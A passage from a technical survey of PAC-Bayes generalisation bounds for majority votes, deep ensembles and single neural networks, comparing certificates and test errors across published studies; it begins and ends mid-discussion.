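In their main experiments, they therefore trained the networks on the full training set and split the test set in half. They used one half to choose the weights and compute the bound and the other to measure the error, then swapped the halves. They acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison, because the other methods could have used the extra data for training. The setup fits cases where new labelled data arrive only after training, for example when a hospital adapts a centrally trained model.

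### Results on four datasets

The experiments used IMDB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EyePACS. For IMDB, a network decides whether a film review is positive, and for EyePACS, it looks for sight-threatening diabetic disease in retina photographs. Hauptvogel and Igel took the results for Bayesian ensembles from the papers that had proposed or benchmarked them. They also added checkpoints, which are copies of each network saved earlier in training, to the ensemble as additional members.

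The table converts their accuracies to error rates. The equal-weights column uses only the final networks, while the tandem-weights column and both certificate columns also include the checkpoints. All certificates hold with 95% confidence.

| Task and network | Best single network | Bayesian ensemble | Equal weights | Tandem weights | Certificate, equal weights | Certificate, tandem weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
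| IMDB, CNN-LSTM | 14.7% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8.2% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 5.7% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 44.1% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 3.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 25.5% | 21.9% | 20.6% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 20.2% | 17.2% | 17.0% | 17.1% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
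| EyePACS, ResNet-50 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.7% | 31.4% | 30.5% |

The test errors are for averaged probabilities, whereas the certificates cover the majority vote. The two rules' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for these ensembles.

Equal weights matched or beat the Bayesian ensemble in every row, but most of the equally weighted ensembles were larger. On IMDB, the Bayesian ensemble had 7 members, and the equally weighted one needed at least 20 to match it. Hauptvogel and Igel therefore ran a second comparison on two tasks, in which the whole ensemble got only as many passes through the training data as the Bayesian method used. For some ensemble sizes, the separately trained networks still had slightly lower errors, at 12.7% against 13.0% on IMDB and 6.3% against 6.4% on CIFAR-10.

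Tandem weights use extra labelled data but were little better than equal weights when only the final networks voted. The largest gain was 0.1 percentage points, on IMDB, or 25 of its 25,000 test reviews.

Tandem weights were more useful with checkpoints, some of which are poor networks. When all checkpoints voted with equal weights, the error rose from 3.3% to 4.0% for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and from 20.6% to 22.0% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Tandem weights removed nearly all of this increase. The clearest case was an IMDB experiment in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell during training. With tandem weights, eight final networks had an error of 25.9%. Using ten checkpoints from each run reduced the error to 12.6%, the best result on that task.

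Hauptvogel and Igel conclude that it is unnecessary to decide when to stop training a network, because its checkpoints can be weighted afterwards. The data otherwise used to pick the stopping point can be used to choose the weights.

### How good are these certificates?

The largest improvement in the table is for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the certificate fell from 57.5% to 25.7%. Most of this improvement seems to come from discarding poor checkpoints. In the experiment with limited training, which used only final networks, equal weights already gave ResNet-20 a certificate of 28.2%, and tandem weights did not change it.

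The certificates are also looser than simpler methods would give for the same networks. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a certificate of 16.7% from 5,000 images implies a measured tandem loss of at least 2.6%, which is more than half the best single network's error of 3.9%. The factor-two bound should therefore be tighter unless the average member is much worse than the best one. If all the final networks had an error of 3.9%, the factor-two bound would be about 10% for equal weights. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives about 56%, compared with the reported 87.3%.

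A plain held-out bound is even tighter. Equal weights do not depend on the held-out images, so the Chernoff bound applies directly to the averaged prediction. With an error of 3.3% on 5,000 images, it gives an upper bound of 4.0%. It can also cover an ensemble with tandem weights if it uses the half of the test set that was not used to choose them. The tandem certificate does not need this separate half, but on these tasks it is more than ten percentage points looser.

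The reason to use the tandem bound in deep ensembles is therefore the weights it selects. On IMDB and CIFAR-10, Hauptvogel and Igel found that minimising the factor-two bound put all the weight on a single network, whereas minimising the tandem bound spread it over networks from several training runs.

### Do draws from a posterior err together?

Hauptvogel and Igel argue that a Bayesian posterior is a poor source of ensemble members because it expresses uncertainty about which single network is best. This uncertainty disappears as data accumulate. If one network's average log-loss is 0.01 lower than another's, 5,000 examples multiply the odds in its favour by e⁵⁰, even if the other network would have corrected many of its errors.

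For continuous weights, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the weights that fit the data best, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n. Networks drawn from such a narrow distribution compute nearly the same function and make the same errors. The tandem loss is then close to the Gibbs risk, and the majority vote is hardly better than a single network.

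The Gaussian posteriors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues show a similar pattern, although they are not Bayesian. With a random prior on MNIST, the majority vote was no more accurate than the single network at the mean weights, so voting removed only the errors that noise in the weights had added. Voting among separately trained networks also cancels errors that remain without noise, which is how the ResNet-20 ensemble reduced the error from 8.2% to 6.2%.

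The theorem does not strictly apply to neural networks. It assumes that different weights always give different functions, but a network's symmetries allow different weights to give the same function. The posterior may also still be broad when a network has far more weights than examples. Hauptvogel and Igel concede that the limit may have little practical relevance for large networks, where the best single member may already be close to optimal. They maintain that draws from the posterior will still tend to behave alike when data are finite.

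One argument for Bayesian ensembles is that no other method can consistently achieve lower error than Bayesian averaging, given the correct model space and prior, as Pedro Domingos wrote in 2000. Hauptvogel and Igel reply that this condition usually fails, since an average of networks is generally not itself a network of the same architecture. A Bayesian could instead put the prior on whole ensembles, as Monteith and colleagues did in 2011, but this takes too much computation for large networks.

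Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov replied differently in 2020. They take the goal to be an accurate predictive distribution, and argue that separately trained networks approximate the Bayesian average because they represent different regions of the posterior. On this view, the good results of equally weighted ensembles support Bayesian averaging. Hauptvogel and Igel accept that such ensembles can be read this way, but point out that the two views differ when the weights change. Giving little weight to the most probable network can make sense for an ensemble but is hard to justify as Bayesian inference.

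They also acknowledge that Bayesian averaging can improve a network's estimates of its own uncertainty. Their comparison measured only accuracy, so it did not test this advantage.

### Later bounds for votes

Hennequin, Zitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Weighted Majority Vote Learning*, extended the factor-two bound, the tandem bound and the C-bound to data with several "views", such as a colour image and a depth image of the same object. Their method learns one set of weights for the classifiers within each view and another for the views themselves. They replace the KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that has the KL as a limiting case, but can use only the members that are at least as large as the KL. They acknowledge that this may loosen the bounds.

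Their vote over several views was generally more accurate than a vote within one view. The factor-two bound was again the tightest in all their settings, which they attribute to low disagreement between the classifiers. Joining all views into one long input often gave tighter certificates than keeping them separate, probably because separate views add divergence terms to the bound.

Larsen and Schalburg (2025) work outside PAC-Bayes theory in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. They bound the error of a vote using its margin, which is how clearly the correct label wins on the training examples. They prove the first margin-based bound with an asymptotically tight trade-off between the margin, the number of classifiers available to the vote, and other quantities.

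## Votes with random weights and guarantees for a single draw

The bounds in the previous section certify a vote indirectly, through the errors of one or two voters drawn from it. Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021) instead draw the whole vote in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*. They fix M voters and make Q a distribution over their weights. Each draw from Q is a vector of M weights that add up to one, which defines a complete majority vote.

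The Gibbs risk R(Q) is now the average error of these votes. When the voters correct each other's mistakes, R(Q) is low, and the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem bounds it without a factor of two. The bound applies to a random vote that draws new weights for every input.

### The expected error in closed form

Zantedeschi and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for random weights that add up to one. It has a positive parameter αⱼ for each voter j. The average weight of voter j is αⱼ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the weights vary less as that sum grows. If every parameter is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely.

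A drawn vote errs on an example if the voters that are wrong there hold at least half of the weight. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the total weight of any group of voters follows a Beta distribution. Its two parameters are the sum of the αⱼ inside the group and the sum outside it. If A is the sum over the voters that are right on the example and B the sum over those that are wrong, then

probability that the drawn vote errs = I(A, B),

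where I is the regularised incomplete beta function at 1/2, which standard software can compute. The average of this expression over the training examples is r(Q), so no sampling is necessary. It is also a smooth function of the parameters, so gradient descent can minimise the certificate directly.

Suppose one of three voters is wrong on an input, and the voters' weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. If all three parameters are 1, the drawn vote is wrong with probability 0.25. If they are all 10, the probability is 0.031, because the weights stay close to one third each. As the parameters grow further, the drawn vote approaches the vote with the mean weights, which is correct on this input. As the parameters shrink towards zero, nearly all the weight falls on one random voter, and the probability approaches 1/3, the chance that a single randomly drawn voter is wrong.

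The gain is largest with many weak voters. In the earlier example, a different 40% of the voters are wrong on each input, so the factor-two bound is 80%. With 100 voters and all parameters equal to 1, the random vote is wrong on about 2% of inputs. If the prior is the same distribution, the KL divergence is zero, and 10,000 training examples give a certificate of just under 3% with 95% confidence.

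### The price of many voters

When a draw from Q is a single voter, the KL from a uniform prior is at most ln M, but the KL between two Dirichlet distributions has no such limit. Raising every parameter from 1 to 10 gives a KL of 1.6 for three voters, 76 for 100 and 766 for 1,000. Zantedeschi and colleagues point out that the certificate therefore loosens as the number of voters grows. With the same parameters, the KL is also as large for a hundred copies of one voter as for a hundred different voters.

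In their experiments on two-class data, they used decision stumps as voters. Each stump compares a single feature with a threshold, and they set ten thresholds per feature before seeing the data. For tasks with more than two classes, they split the training data in half, grew 100 decision trees on each half and computed each set's errors on the half it was not grown on. The certificate bounds the average risk of two random votes, one over each set of trees.

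The table compares the random vote with the binomial bound, which was the tightest of the older bounds on these six datasets. All certificates hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Binomial certificate, fixed vote | Test error, fixed vote | Certificate, random vote | Test error, random vote | Doubled, for the mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11.5% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
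| Phishing | 24.6% | 6.8% | 13.5% | 8.1% | 27.0% |
| CodRNA | 36.2% | 12.4% | 15.2% | 11.8% | 30.3% |
| Adult | 41.1% | 16.2% | 24.9% | 22.5% | 49.7% |
| Pendigits | 8.6% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| MNIST | 30.6% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 31.0% |

The random vote had the lowest certificate on all thirteen datasets in the study, but most of this advantage comes from certifying a random predictor. Certifying a fixed vote with the mean weights again requires a factor of two, because where that vote errs, the wrong voters have at least half of the parameter total, so a drawn vote errs there with probability at least 1/2. After doubling, the certificate is lower than the best older one on only two datasets, Mushrooms and CodRNA.

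The KL penalty probably explains the high error on Adult, since the vote on this dataset uses more than a thousand stumps. Zantedeschi and colleagues also trained a version that estimates the error from sampled weights. Its test error on Adult was 24.07% in every run, which suggests that it gave every example the same label.

The errors that Zantedeschi and colleagues report on MNIST look high for a random forest. Leblanc and Germain report an error of 4.3% for a vote over a forest of the same size. Most of the difference is probably because Zantedeschi and colleagues use a stricter definition of error. They count a vote as wrong whenever at least half of the weight is on wrong labels, even if the correct label has more weight than any other, which can happen with ten classes.

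The method showed its clearest gain in accuracy on "two moons", an artificial task with two interleaved half-circles of points. Single stumps classify these points poorly, but a suitable combination separates the classes perfectly. Minimising the factor-two, tandem or C-bound selected too few stumps to do so, whereas the random vote used enough. The random vote's advantage vanished once the variance of the input noise exceeded about 0.35. Zantedeschi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the 0-1 loss, which is the same for a vote that is barely right as for one that is clearly right.

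### Guarantees for one draw that is kept

A learner who needs consistent answers can also draw once from Q and keep the result. A disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound covers this case. Blanchard and Fleuret published the first such bounds in 2007, as did Catoni in separate work. The form below follows from a general theorem that Rivasplata and colleagues proved in 2020.

Let a fixed algorithm compute Q from the sample, and draw w from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

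kl( r(w) ‖ R(w) ) ≤ [ ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The proof is shorter than that of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem because it needs neither a change of measure nor convexity. When exp( n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) ) is multiplied by P(w)/Q(w) and averaged over w drawn from Q, the density Q cancels, which leaves an average over P. This average is M(S) from the earlier proof, and its mean over samples is at most 2√n. Markov's inequality, applied to the sample and the draw together, then gives the bound.

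In the bound for a single draw, the logarithm of the density ratio of Q to P at the drawn weights replaces the KL. Its average over Q is the KL, but its value varies from draw to draw. For a neural network whose weights have Gaussian distributions of the same widths under P and Q, the log ratio is itself Gaussian, with mean KL and standard deviation √(2·KL). In the running example, with 55,000 examples and a KL of 5,000, the standard deviation is 100. A drawn network with a training error of 0.03 typically gets a certificate between 16.0% and 16.4%, compared with 16.2% for the randomised network and 32.4% for the vote.

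The bound also uses the drawn network's own training error. If a tenth of the mass of Q lies on networks that are always wrong, anyone who draws one will see a high training error and get a certificate near 1.

In exchange, the bound covers only one draw from the distribution Q that one algorithm outputs, rather than all Q at once. A learner who draws 1,000 networks and keeps the best one must divide δ by 1,000, which adds 6.9 to the numerator. This has little effect on the bound with 55,000 examples, but a noticeable one with a few hundred.

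The drawn network also keeps the noise in its weights. On average, its error equals that of the randomised network, which was well above the error of the mean-weight network in the MNIST experiments with a random prior. The bound does not cover the mean-weight network, because the probability of drawing exactly the mean is zero.

A further difficulty is that the log ratio changes with every draw, which makes it an unsteady objective for training. Viallard and colleagues published an alternative in 2024 that replaces it with the Rényi divergence D_λ(Q‖P), where λ > 1 is a constant fixed in advance. This divergence depends only on the two distributions. The numerator of the budget becomes

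D_λ(Q‖P) + ((2λ − 1)/(λ − 1)) · ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n).

When λ is above 1, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL. For Gaussians of equal widths, it is λ times the KL. In the running example, λ = 1.5 gives a certificate of 20.6% for the drawn network. The best λ, about 1.03, would give 16.7%, but the best λ is larger when the KL is smaller, and the learner has to choose λ before knowing the KL.

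### Keeping one random vote

Bastian and colleagues applied both bounds to votes with Dirichlet weights. After training, they drew a single weight vector and used it for every input. For the Rényi version, they set λ to 1.5. The table gives certificates at 95% confidence, averaged over ten runs, and the test error of the single draw certified with the density ratio.

| Dataset | Best older certificate, fixed vote | Random vote | One draw, density ratio | One draw, Rényi | Test error, one draw |
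|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11.4% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Haberman | 75.7% | 42.2% | 51.5% | 54.8% | 26.8% |
| Phishing | 24.6% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 16.5% | 7.9% |
| CodRNA | 36.2% | 15.9% | 18.2% | 20.2% | 14.7% |
| Adult | 41.0% | 24.8% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 24.1% |
| Splice | 46.4% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 10.1% |
| MNIST | 30.8% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.6% | 14.8% |

With either bound, the single draw had a lower certificate than every older method on all fifteen datasets. It therefore keeps most of the improvement that doubling the random vote's certificate would cancel. On Phishing, for example, the single draw's certificate is 15.3%, while doubling gives 27.1%.

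The loss relative to the random vote was largest on Haberman, which has only 306 medical records, so any addition to the numerator has a large effect on the bound. With λ = 1.5 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 14.8 for the Rényi bound and 3.0 for the density ratio. But the Rényi bound was easier to optimise. On Adult, training took 438 seconds with the Rényi bound, 603 with the density ratio and 1,795 with the exact formula for the random vote.

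The votes with these tighter certificates were not more accurate. Training with the binomial bound gave test errors of 16.2% on Adult and 7.1% on Splice, both clearly lower than the single draw's. The single draw's error on Adult was 24.07% in all ten runs, so it probably again gave every example the same label.

For tasks with more than two classes, Bastian and colleagues also grow two sets of trees, one on each half of the data. The MNIST certificate of 16.0% therefore bounds the average risk of two drawn votes. Their proof first bounds the risk of each vote separately, using half of the data, but the paper reports only the combined certificate.

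### From the Gibbs risk to a chosen predictor

A disintegrated bound leaves the choice of the predictor to chance. Leblanc and Germain's formula from the earlier section on votes instead applies to a predictor h that the learner chooses:

R(h) = ( R(Q) − b ) / ( a − b ).

As before, a is the average share of Q's mass that errs where h is wrong, and b is the average share that errs where h is right. For the majority vote, a ≥ 1/2 and b ≥ 0 again give the factor of two, so a Gibbs risk of 0.10 gives a bound of 0.20. If a were known to be 0.60, the bound would fall to 0.167. If b were also known to be 0.03, the risk would be 0.07/0.57, or about 0.123.

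When a is larger than b, the fraction rises if R(Q) rises or if a or b falls. An upper bound on R(h) therefore requires an upper bound on R(Q) and lower bounds on a and b, a combination Leblanc and Germain call a triple bound.

One way to get the lower bounds is from data, by applying their version of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem to each group and taking a lower kl inverse, the smallest p that satisfies the inequality. (The paper prints the upper inverse at this point, which would not give a valid bound.)

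The lower bound on a is weak if h makes few training errors. Suppose h errs on 500 of 10,000 examples, the KL is 100, and 80% of Q's mass errs on those 500 examples. At 95% confidence, the theorem then guarantees that a is at least about 0.48, which is uninformative because every vote already satisfies a ≥ 1/2.

The theorem also needs an h fixed in advance, because it treats the examples that h gets wrong as a random sample of all the inputs that h gets wrong. This is no longer valid if h is chosen to fit the data. For example, a network that memorised the sample makes no training errors, so the sample contains none of the inputs it gets wrong. A learner who wants to choose h after training therefore needs lower limits on a and b that hold with certainty for every h it might choose. Then only the bound on R(Q) can fail, and that bound already holds for all Q at once.

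### Where certain limits come from

For a vote, the weights alone determine such limits. If Q picks a single voter, a is at least the smallest sum of weights that reaches one half, as described earlier. Finding this sum means splitting the weights into two groups as evenly as possible, which is known as the partition problem. No known algorithm solves every large instance quickly, but the solver that Leblanc and Germain used took between 10 and 125 milliseconds on average for the votes in their experiments.

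If Q is a Dirichlet distribution and h is the vote with the mean weights, let T be the sum of all the parameters and s the smallest partial sum that reaches T/2. Where h errs, the parameters of the wrong voters add up to at least s, so

a ≥ I(T − s, s).

For three voters with parameters of 1, this limit is 0.75 and the factor of two falls to 1.33. With parameters of 10, the limit is 0.969 and the factor is 1.03, but the KL is higher. With 101 voters and parameters of 1, the limit is only 0.54 and the factor is 1.85, because 51 voters are enough for a bare majority.

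Gaussian weights also give a positive limit on b for two classes. Even if all voters agree and are right, random weights can reverse the result with a small probability, which depends on the size of the mean weights. In the experiments, however, Gaussian weights usually gave looser certificates than the best alternative.

### Tighter certificates and weaker votes

Leblanc and Germain first minimise the certificate for R(Q). To lower the triple bound, they then set small weights to zero, shift weight from small to large ones and rescale. They repeat this for each family of distributions and report the one with the lowest certificate. Besides Adult and CodRNA, whose results appeared earlier, they tested ten datasets, including these eight.

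| Dataset | Best other certificate | Test error | Triple-bound certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 75.2% | 26.5% | 37.8% | 26.5% |
| Mushrooms | 12.2% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Svmguide1 | 17.4% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Phishing | 25.8% | 11.1% | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Pendigits | 12.0% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Sensorless | 15.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | 26.9% | 8.0% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
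| Fashion-MNIST | 40.3% | 18.3% | 26.6% | 25.4% |

The triple bound gave the lowest certificate on all twelve datasets, often about half that of the best alternative. On Haberman, Mushrooms and Svmguide1, the certificate fell by half while the test error did not change. In these three cases Q concentrated on a single voter. Halving the factor-two bound requires the limit on *a* to be close to 1, which happens only if one voter has nearly all the weight. The certified vote is then practically a single stump, whose error can be bounded without the factor of two.

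On MNIST, a Q that picks a single tree had a certificate of 23.6% and a test error of 22.6%, while Dirichlet weights had a certificate of 31.3% and a test error of 4.3%. Choosing the family with the lower certificate therefore led to a vote with five times as many errors. The likely cause is the first stage of training, because minimising the Gibbs risk of single trees puts the weight on a few of them. Leblanc and Germain found that the later adjustments to the weights hardly changed the test errors, so they are not the cause.

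Dirichlet weights did better on Pendigits and Sensorless, lowering both the certificate and the test error. On Sensorless, the certificate is one eleventh of the best alternative in the same study. But Zantedeschi and colleagues had already obtained 1.3% on Sensorless and 8.6% on Pendigits with the binomial bound and forests of the same size, so any improvement over the best earlier results is much smaller than it appears in the table.

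Leblanc and Germain leave the extension to neural networks for future work. It would need limits on a and b from another source, since a single network has no voting weights to derive them from.

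## Bounds for one fixed network: margins, smoothness and compression

People usually deploy a single network with fixed weights. If Q is centred on those weights, the deployed network is the mean-weight network, which a bound on the Gibbs risk does not cover. In the two-weight example, the mean-weight network was wrong on every input although every network drawn from Q was right. Certifying the deployed network requires either additional information about how outputs or losses change with the weights, or a Q that contains only that network.

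### The convex case

If the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss at the mean of Q is at most the average loss over Q. Any upper bound on that average therefore also applies to the mean-weight network, without a factor of two.

Linear regression with the squared loss is an example. With one weight of mean μ and standard deviation σ,

average over Q of (wx − y)² = (μx − y)² + σ²x².

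The first term is the loss of the mean-weight predictor, and the second is the extra loss from the noise. The certificate includes both, although it covers a predictor without noise. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, interpret the extra loss on the training data as a measure of flatness and point out that it need not shrink as the sample grows. With Gaussian weights, the argument also needs a PAC-Bayes theorem for unbounded losses, because a convex function defined on all weight vectors has no upper bound unless it is constant.

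The 0-1 loss is not convex even for linear classifiers, which is why their certificate included a factor of two. For neural networks, the usual training losses are not convex in the weights either. The network max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) outputs |x| for the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but it outputs zero everywhere at their midpoint, (0, 0). If |x| is the correct output, the squared loss is zero for both pairs of weights and x² at the midpoint. The same problem arises in any network with hidden units, because averaging two equivalent arrangements of the units usually changes the function.

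### Margins and products of spectral norms

A network that classifies the training data confidently can tolerate some noise in its weights. Let the network output a score for each class. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and the network misclassifies the example if the margin is negative. Let r_γ(μ) be the share of training examples on which the mean-weight network has a margin of at most γ.

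Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, assume that, with probability at least 1/2 over Q, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. They discard the rest of Q, which raises the KL divergence to at most 2KL(Q‖P) + 2. Each remaining network's margins differ from those of the mean-weight network by less than γ/2.

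This links the two kinds of network in both directions. If the mean-weight network is wrong on a new example, every remaining network has a margin below γ/2 there. If a remaining network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the mean-weight network has a margin below γ. Applying the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem to the loss that is 1 for margins of at most γ/2 therefore gives, for a γ fixed in advance,

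R(μ) ≤ kl⁻¹( r_γ(μ), [ 2KL(Q‖P) + 2 + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ).

Neyshabur and colleagues use an older square-root form of the theorem. In the running example, with 55,000 examples and a KL of 5,000, suppose 3% of the training margins are at most γ. The certificate for the mean-weight network would be 24.7%, compared with 16.2% for the randomised network and 32.4% for the vote. The margin argument would therefore add only 8.5 percentage points to the randomised network's certificate, and the hard part is satisfying the argument's assumption.

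Nobody can test the assumption on every possible input, so it has to follow from the weights. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, never increases the distance between two vectors. A disturbance in one layer can therefore grow by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. For a network with d weight matrices, noise matrices U₁, …, U_d and inputs of length at most B, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that

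change in output ≤ e · B · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_d‖ · ( ‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖ ),

provided that each noise matrix has at most 1/d of its layer's spectral norm. The factor e appears because the noise also makes each layer stretch vectors by up to 1 + 1/d times as much, and (1 + 1/d)^d is below e.

In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing another by it leaves the function unchanged. We can therefore assume that all layers have the same spectral norm β. If each layer has at most h units, the assumption about the noise holds for a standard deviation of

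σ = γ / ( 42 · d · B · β^(d−1) · √(h ln(4dh)) ).

With a prior centred at zero and the same σ, the KL is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so

KL = 882 · d² · h · ln(4dh) · (Bβ^d/γ)² · ( ‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_d‖_F² ) / β²,

where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights in a layer. The prior cannot depend on the trained β, so the proof uses a grid of values for σ and a union bound.

This KL is very large even under favourable assumptions. Suppose a network has three weight matrices and 600 units per layer, and Bβ^d equals γ. Bβ^d cannot be much smaller than a margin the network actually reaches, because it is an upper limit on the length of the output vector. Suppose also that ‖W‖_F² equals β² in every layer, the smallest value possible, reached only when the matrices have rank one. The KL is then about 127 million, whereas Dziugaite and Roy measured 5,144 for their network with 600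 hidden units. Even if every training margin were above γ, certifying an error of 50% would take about 370 million examples.

The bound worsens quickly as the norms grow. If all three spectral norms double while the margin stays the same, the KL grows by a factor of 64. With ten layers, it grows by a factor of about a million.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) interprets the product of norms as the network's global Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. A disturbance reaches this limit only if every layer stretches it as much as possible, which is very pessimistic for real data. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bound is much tighter than theirs. They also show that their bound can improve on one based on the VC dimension only if the weight matrices have special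 structure, such as low rank. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky obtained a similar bound in 2017 with a different proof. The revised version of their bound is always at least as good as that of Neyshabur and colleagues, but it contains the same product of norms.

### Allowing rare changes in the margin

The assumption becomes much weaker if the noise may occasionally change a margin by a large amount. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, give a bound of this kind for networks whose output varies smoothly with the weights. Leaving out some constants and details, it reads

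R(μ) ≤ r_γ(μ) + KL(Q‖P)/(2n) + c₀ exp( −min(c₂γ², c₁γ) ).

The last term accounts for the probability that noise changes the margin substantially. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that this term does not contain n, so at a fixed margin, collecting more data does not reduce it.

Banerjee and colleagues extend the bound to ReLU networks by noting that, for any one input, a ReLU network acts as a network without ReLUs that keeps only the active connections. Noise can change which connections are active, so they require a larger margin on the training data. Their approach avoids the product of spectral norms.

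They also let the width of Q for each weight depend on the curvature of the training loss, meaning its second derivative with respect to that weight. With a prior of standard deviation σ, a weight adds to the curvature part of the KL only if its curvature exceeds 1/σ². For σ = 0.1 the threshold is 100, and a weight with a curvature of 1,000 adds ln 10, or 2.3, before the factor 1/(2n). The KL also includes the squared distance from the initial weights, divided by σ². A weight with high curvature can therefore add little to the KL if it has hardly moved and its prior is narrow.

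In their experiments, the bound fell with more training data and rose with the share of random labels. Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, object that the proof assumes limits on the network's gradients and second derivatives across all weight values. They add that the bound as published cannot be evaluated and does not decrease with n. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how curvature and distance behave than about the error rate of a particular network.

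Biggs and Guedj make the allowance for rare changes explicit. Suppose that, for each input separately, the noise changes the margin by more than γ/2 with probability at most ε. Then, with the usual confidence,

kl( r_γ(μ) + ε ‖ R(μ) − ε ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n,

where the left-hand side counts as zero if its second argument is below its first. Setting ε to about 1/n makes the allowance vanish as the sample grows. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, insisting on ε = 0 can force the KL to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas a small positive ε removes this dependence.

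For linear classifiers, the factor-two bound also certifies the mean weights, so we can compare the two methods. In the earlier case of 1,000 training examples, all with a normalised margin of 0.25, the best factor-two certificate was 15.3%, at a KL of 50. To bring ε down to 1/1,000, Biggs and Guedj's method needs noise about three times smaller relative to the weights, which raises the KL to 442 and the certificate to 36.7%.

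### Networks with one hidden layer of erf units

For deep ReLU networks, Biggs and Guedj obtain a slightly better bound than Neyshabur and colleagues, but it still contains the product of spectral norms. They avoid the product for networks with one hidden layer of K erf units,

F(x) = V · erf( Ux / (√2‖x‖) ),

where U and V are the matrices of hidden and output weights. Each erf unit is the average of a random sign unit, so F is proportional to the average output of a randomly drawn network. A single draw can be far from this average, but the mean of many draws is close to it with high probability, as the margin argument requires.

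Let v be the largest output weight in absolute value and U₀ the initial hidden weights. In the explicit version that Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive from the proof, the main part of the budget is

(17 ln n / n) · (2vK/γ)² · ( ‖U − U₀‖_F²/(2K) + ln 2 · ‖V‖_F²/(v²K) ).

With 60,000 examples and γ equal to a tenth of vK, the factors before the last bracket multiply to 1.25. If there are ten classes and the output weights are typically a third of the largest one, the V term alone makes the budget 0.96. The certificate would then be about 62%, even if the hidden weights had not moved and every training margin exceeded γ.

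Biggs and Guedj report that their bounds were generally vacuous, although learned priors gave some non-vacuous but loose values in preliminary experiments. They therefore tested whether the complexity term followed the generalisation error when they changed the training settings. It did for training set size and to some extent for learning rate, but not for network width.

Biggs and Guedj obtained non-vacuous bounds in their later paper, which treats the fixed network as a majority vote. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) describes their result as the first non-vacuous bound for the learned model itself rather than for a stand-in. Biggs and Guedj's method also covers GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but it requires inputs rescaled to length one and does not extend directly to deep networks.

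### The Jensen gap

Lemire Paquin and colleagues start from an identity instead of a margin. Let R and r now stand for the true and training averages of any loss, not only the 0-1 loss. Then

R(μ) − r(μ) = [ R(Q) − r(Q) ] + { [ R(μ) − R(Q) ] − [ r(μ) − r(Q) ] }.

The identity holds for every network and every Q, because the terms on the right that contain Q cancel. A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the first bracket. The expression in braces is therefore exactly what moving from the randomised network to the mean-weight network adds.

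This extra term is the generalisation gap of the Jensen gap, which is the difference between its average over new examples and its average over the training examples. On a single example, the Jensen gap is the loss of the mean-weight network minus the average loss over Q. Its average is therefore R(μ) − R(Q) over new examples and r(μ) − r(Q) over the training examples.

In the two-weight example, the mean-weight network is always wrong and every network drawn from Q is right. The Jensen gap is therefore 1 on every example, training or new, and adds nothing to the bound. The bound remains correct because it starts from the training error of the mean-weight network, which is also 1. Averaging the weights is a problem for this bound only if it raises the error more on new examples than on training examples.

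The price depends on unknown true losses, so the learner needs an upper bound on it. Since the learner also chooses μ after seeing the data, the bound must hold for all the mean weights it might choose. Lemire Paquin and colleagues consider all μ of length at most ρ and use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on the sample. The result requires several assumptions:

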